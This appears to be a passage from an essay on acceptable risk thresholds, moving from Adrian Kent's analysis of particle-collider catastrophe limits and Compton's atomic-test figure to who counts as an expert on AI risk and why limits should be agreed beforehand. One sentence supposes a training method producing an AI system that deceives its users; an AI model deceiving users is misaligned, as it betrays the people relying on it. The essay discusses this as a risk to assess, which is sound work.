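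The CERN panel's limit of 2 in 10⁹ per year is slightly too high to meet the asteroid standard and about two million times too high to meet the radioactive waste standard. Two people could agree on the physics and still disagree about whether to switch on the machine. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed the asteroid standard as a possible justification. Kent finds it unpersuasive, because people are not normally entitled to add an avoidable danger just because an unavoidable natural one exists.

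Kent acknowledges that the stricter standards leave out the benefits of research, which might one day save lives. Bostrom's calculation about flawed analyses also implies that no argument can establish a risk as low as 1 in 10¹⁵, because the argument is far more likely than that to contain a mistake. A government that strictly applied such a standard might therefore have to forbid any experiment that someone could imagine leading to disaster. Kent considers it too early to worry about this and thinks more research before the collider opened could have lowered the limits substantially.

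*Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. The essay applies this to AI. Few people would reject the principle, but the slogan doesn't help in choosing between a threshold of 1 in 10⁹ and one of 1 in 10²².

Physicists had made this kind of judgement privately before. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that could have produced the figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question at the time, suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high. Both the probability and the threshold seem to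 have been Compton's own opinion.

### When technical knowledge covers only part of the question

The collider was a favourable case for technical experts because the risk from strangelets did not depend on how people behave. AI researchers' expertise covers less of what determines the risk from AI. They can judge whether a training method is likely to produce a system that deceives its users, but the risk also depends on institutions, including whether a company would release that system anyway or a government would give it control of weapons. Technical experts can also misjudge questions within their own field, as the virologists did when they forecast novices' laboratory skills less accurately than superforecasters did.

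Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who notes that a software developer is not necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. The comparison supports the claim that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers, but it overstates the expertise of people who specialise in those dangers. Security experts learn from thousands of real attacks, while specialists in AI catastrophe have never had a real case to study. Specialists who lack technical knowledge may also worry about a kind of system that nobody is going to build.

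Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and to include experts who have no stake in it. Such experts are hard to find in AI, because company researchers depend on the technology's success and many safety specialists have built careers on its dangers. Agreeing on limits first would still help separate facts from values. Surveys usually ask AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is, but not how likely it would have to be before they wanted to stop. Two researchers who both answer 5% may therefore favour opposite policies, because one finds that risk far too high and the other thinks the benefits justify it.
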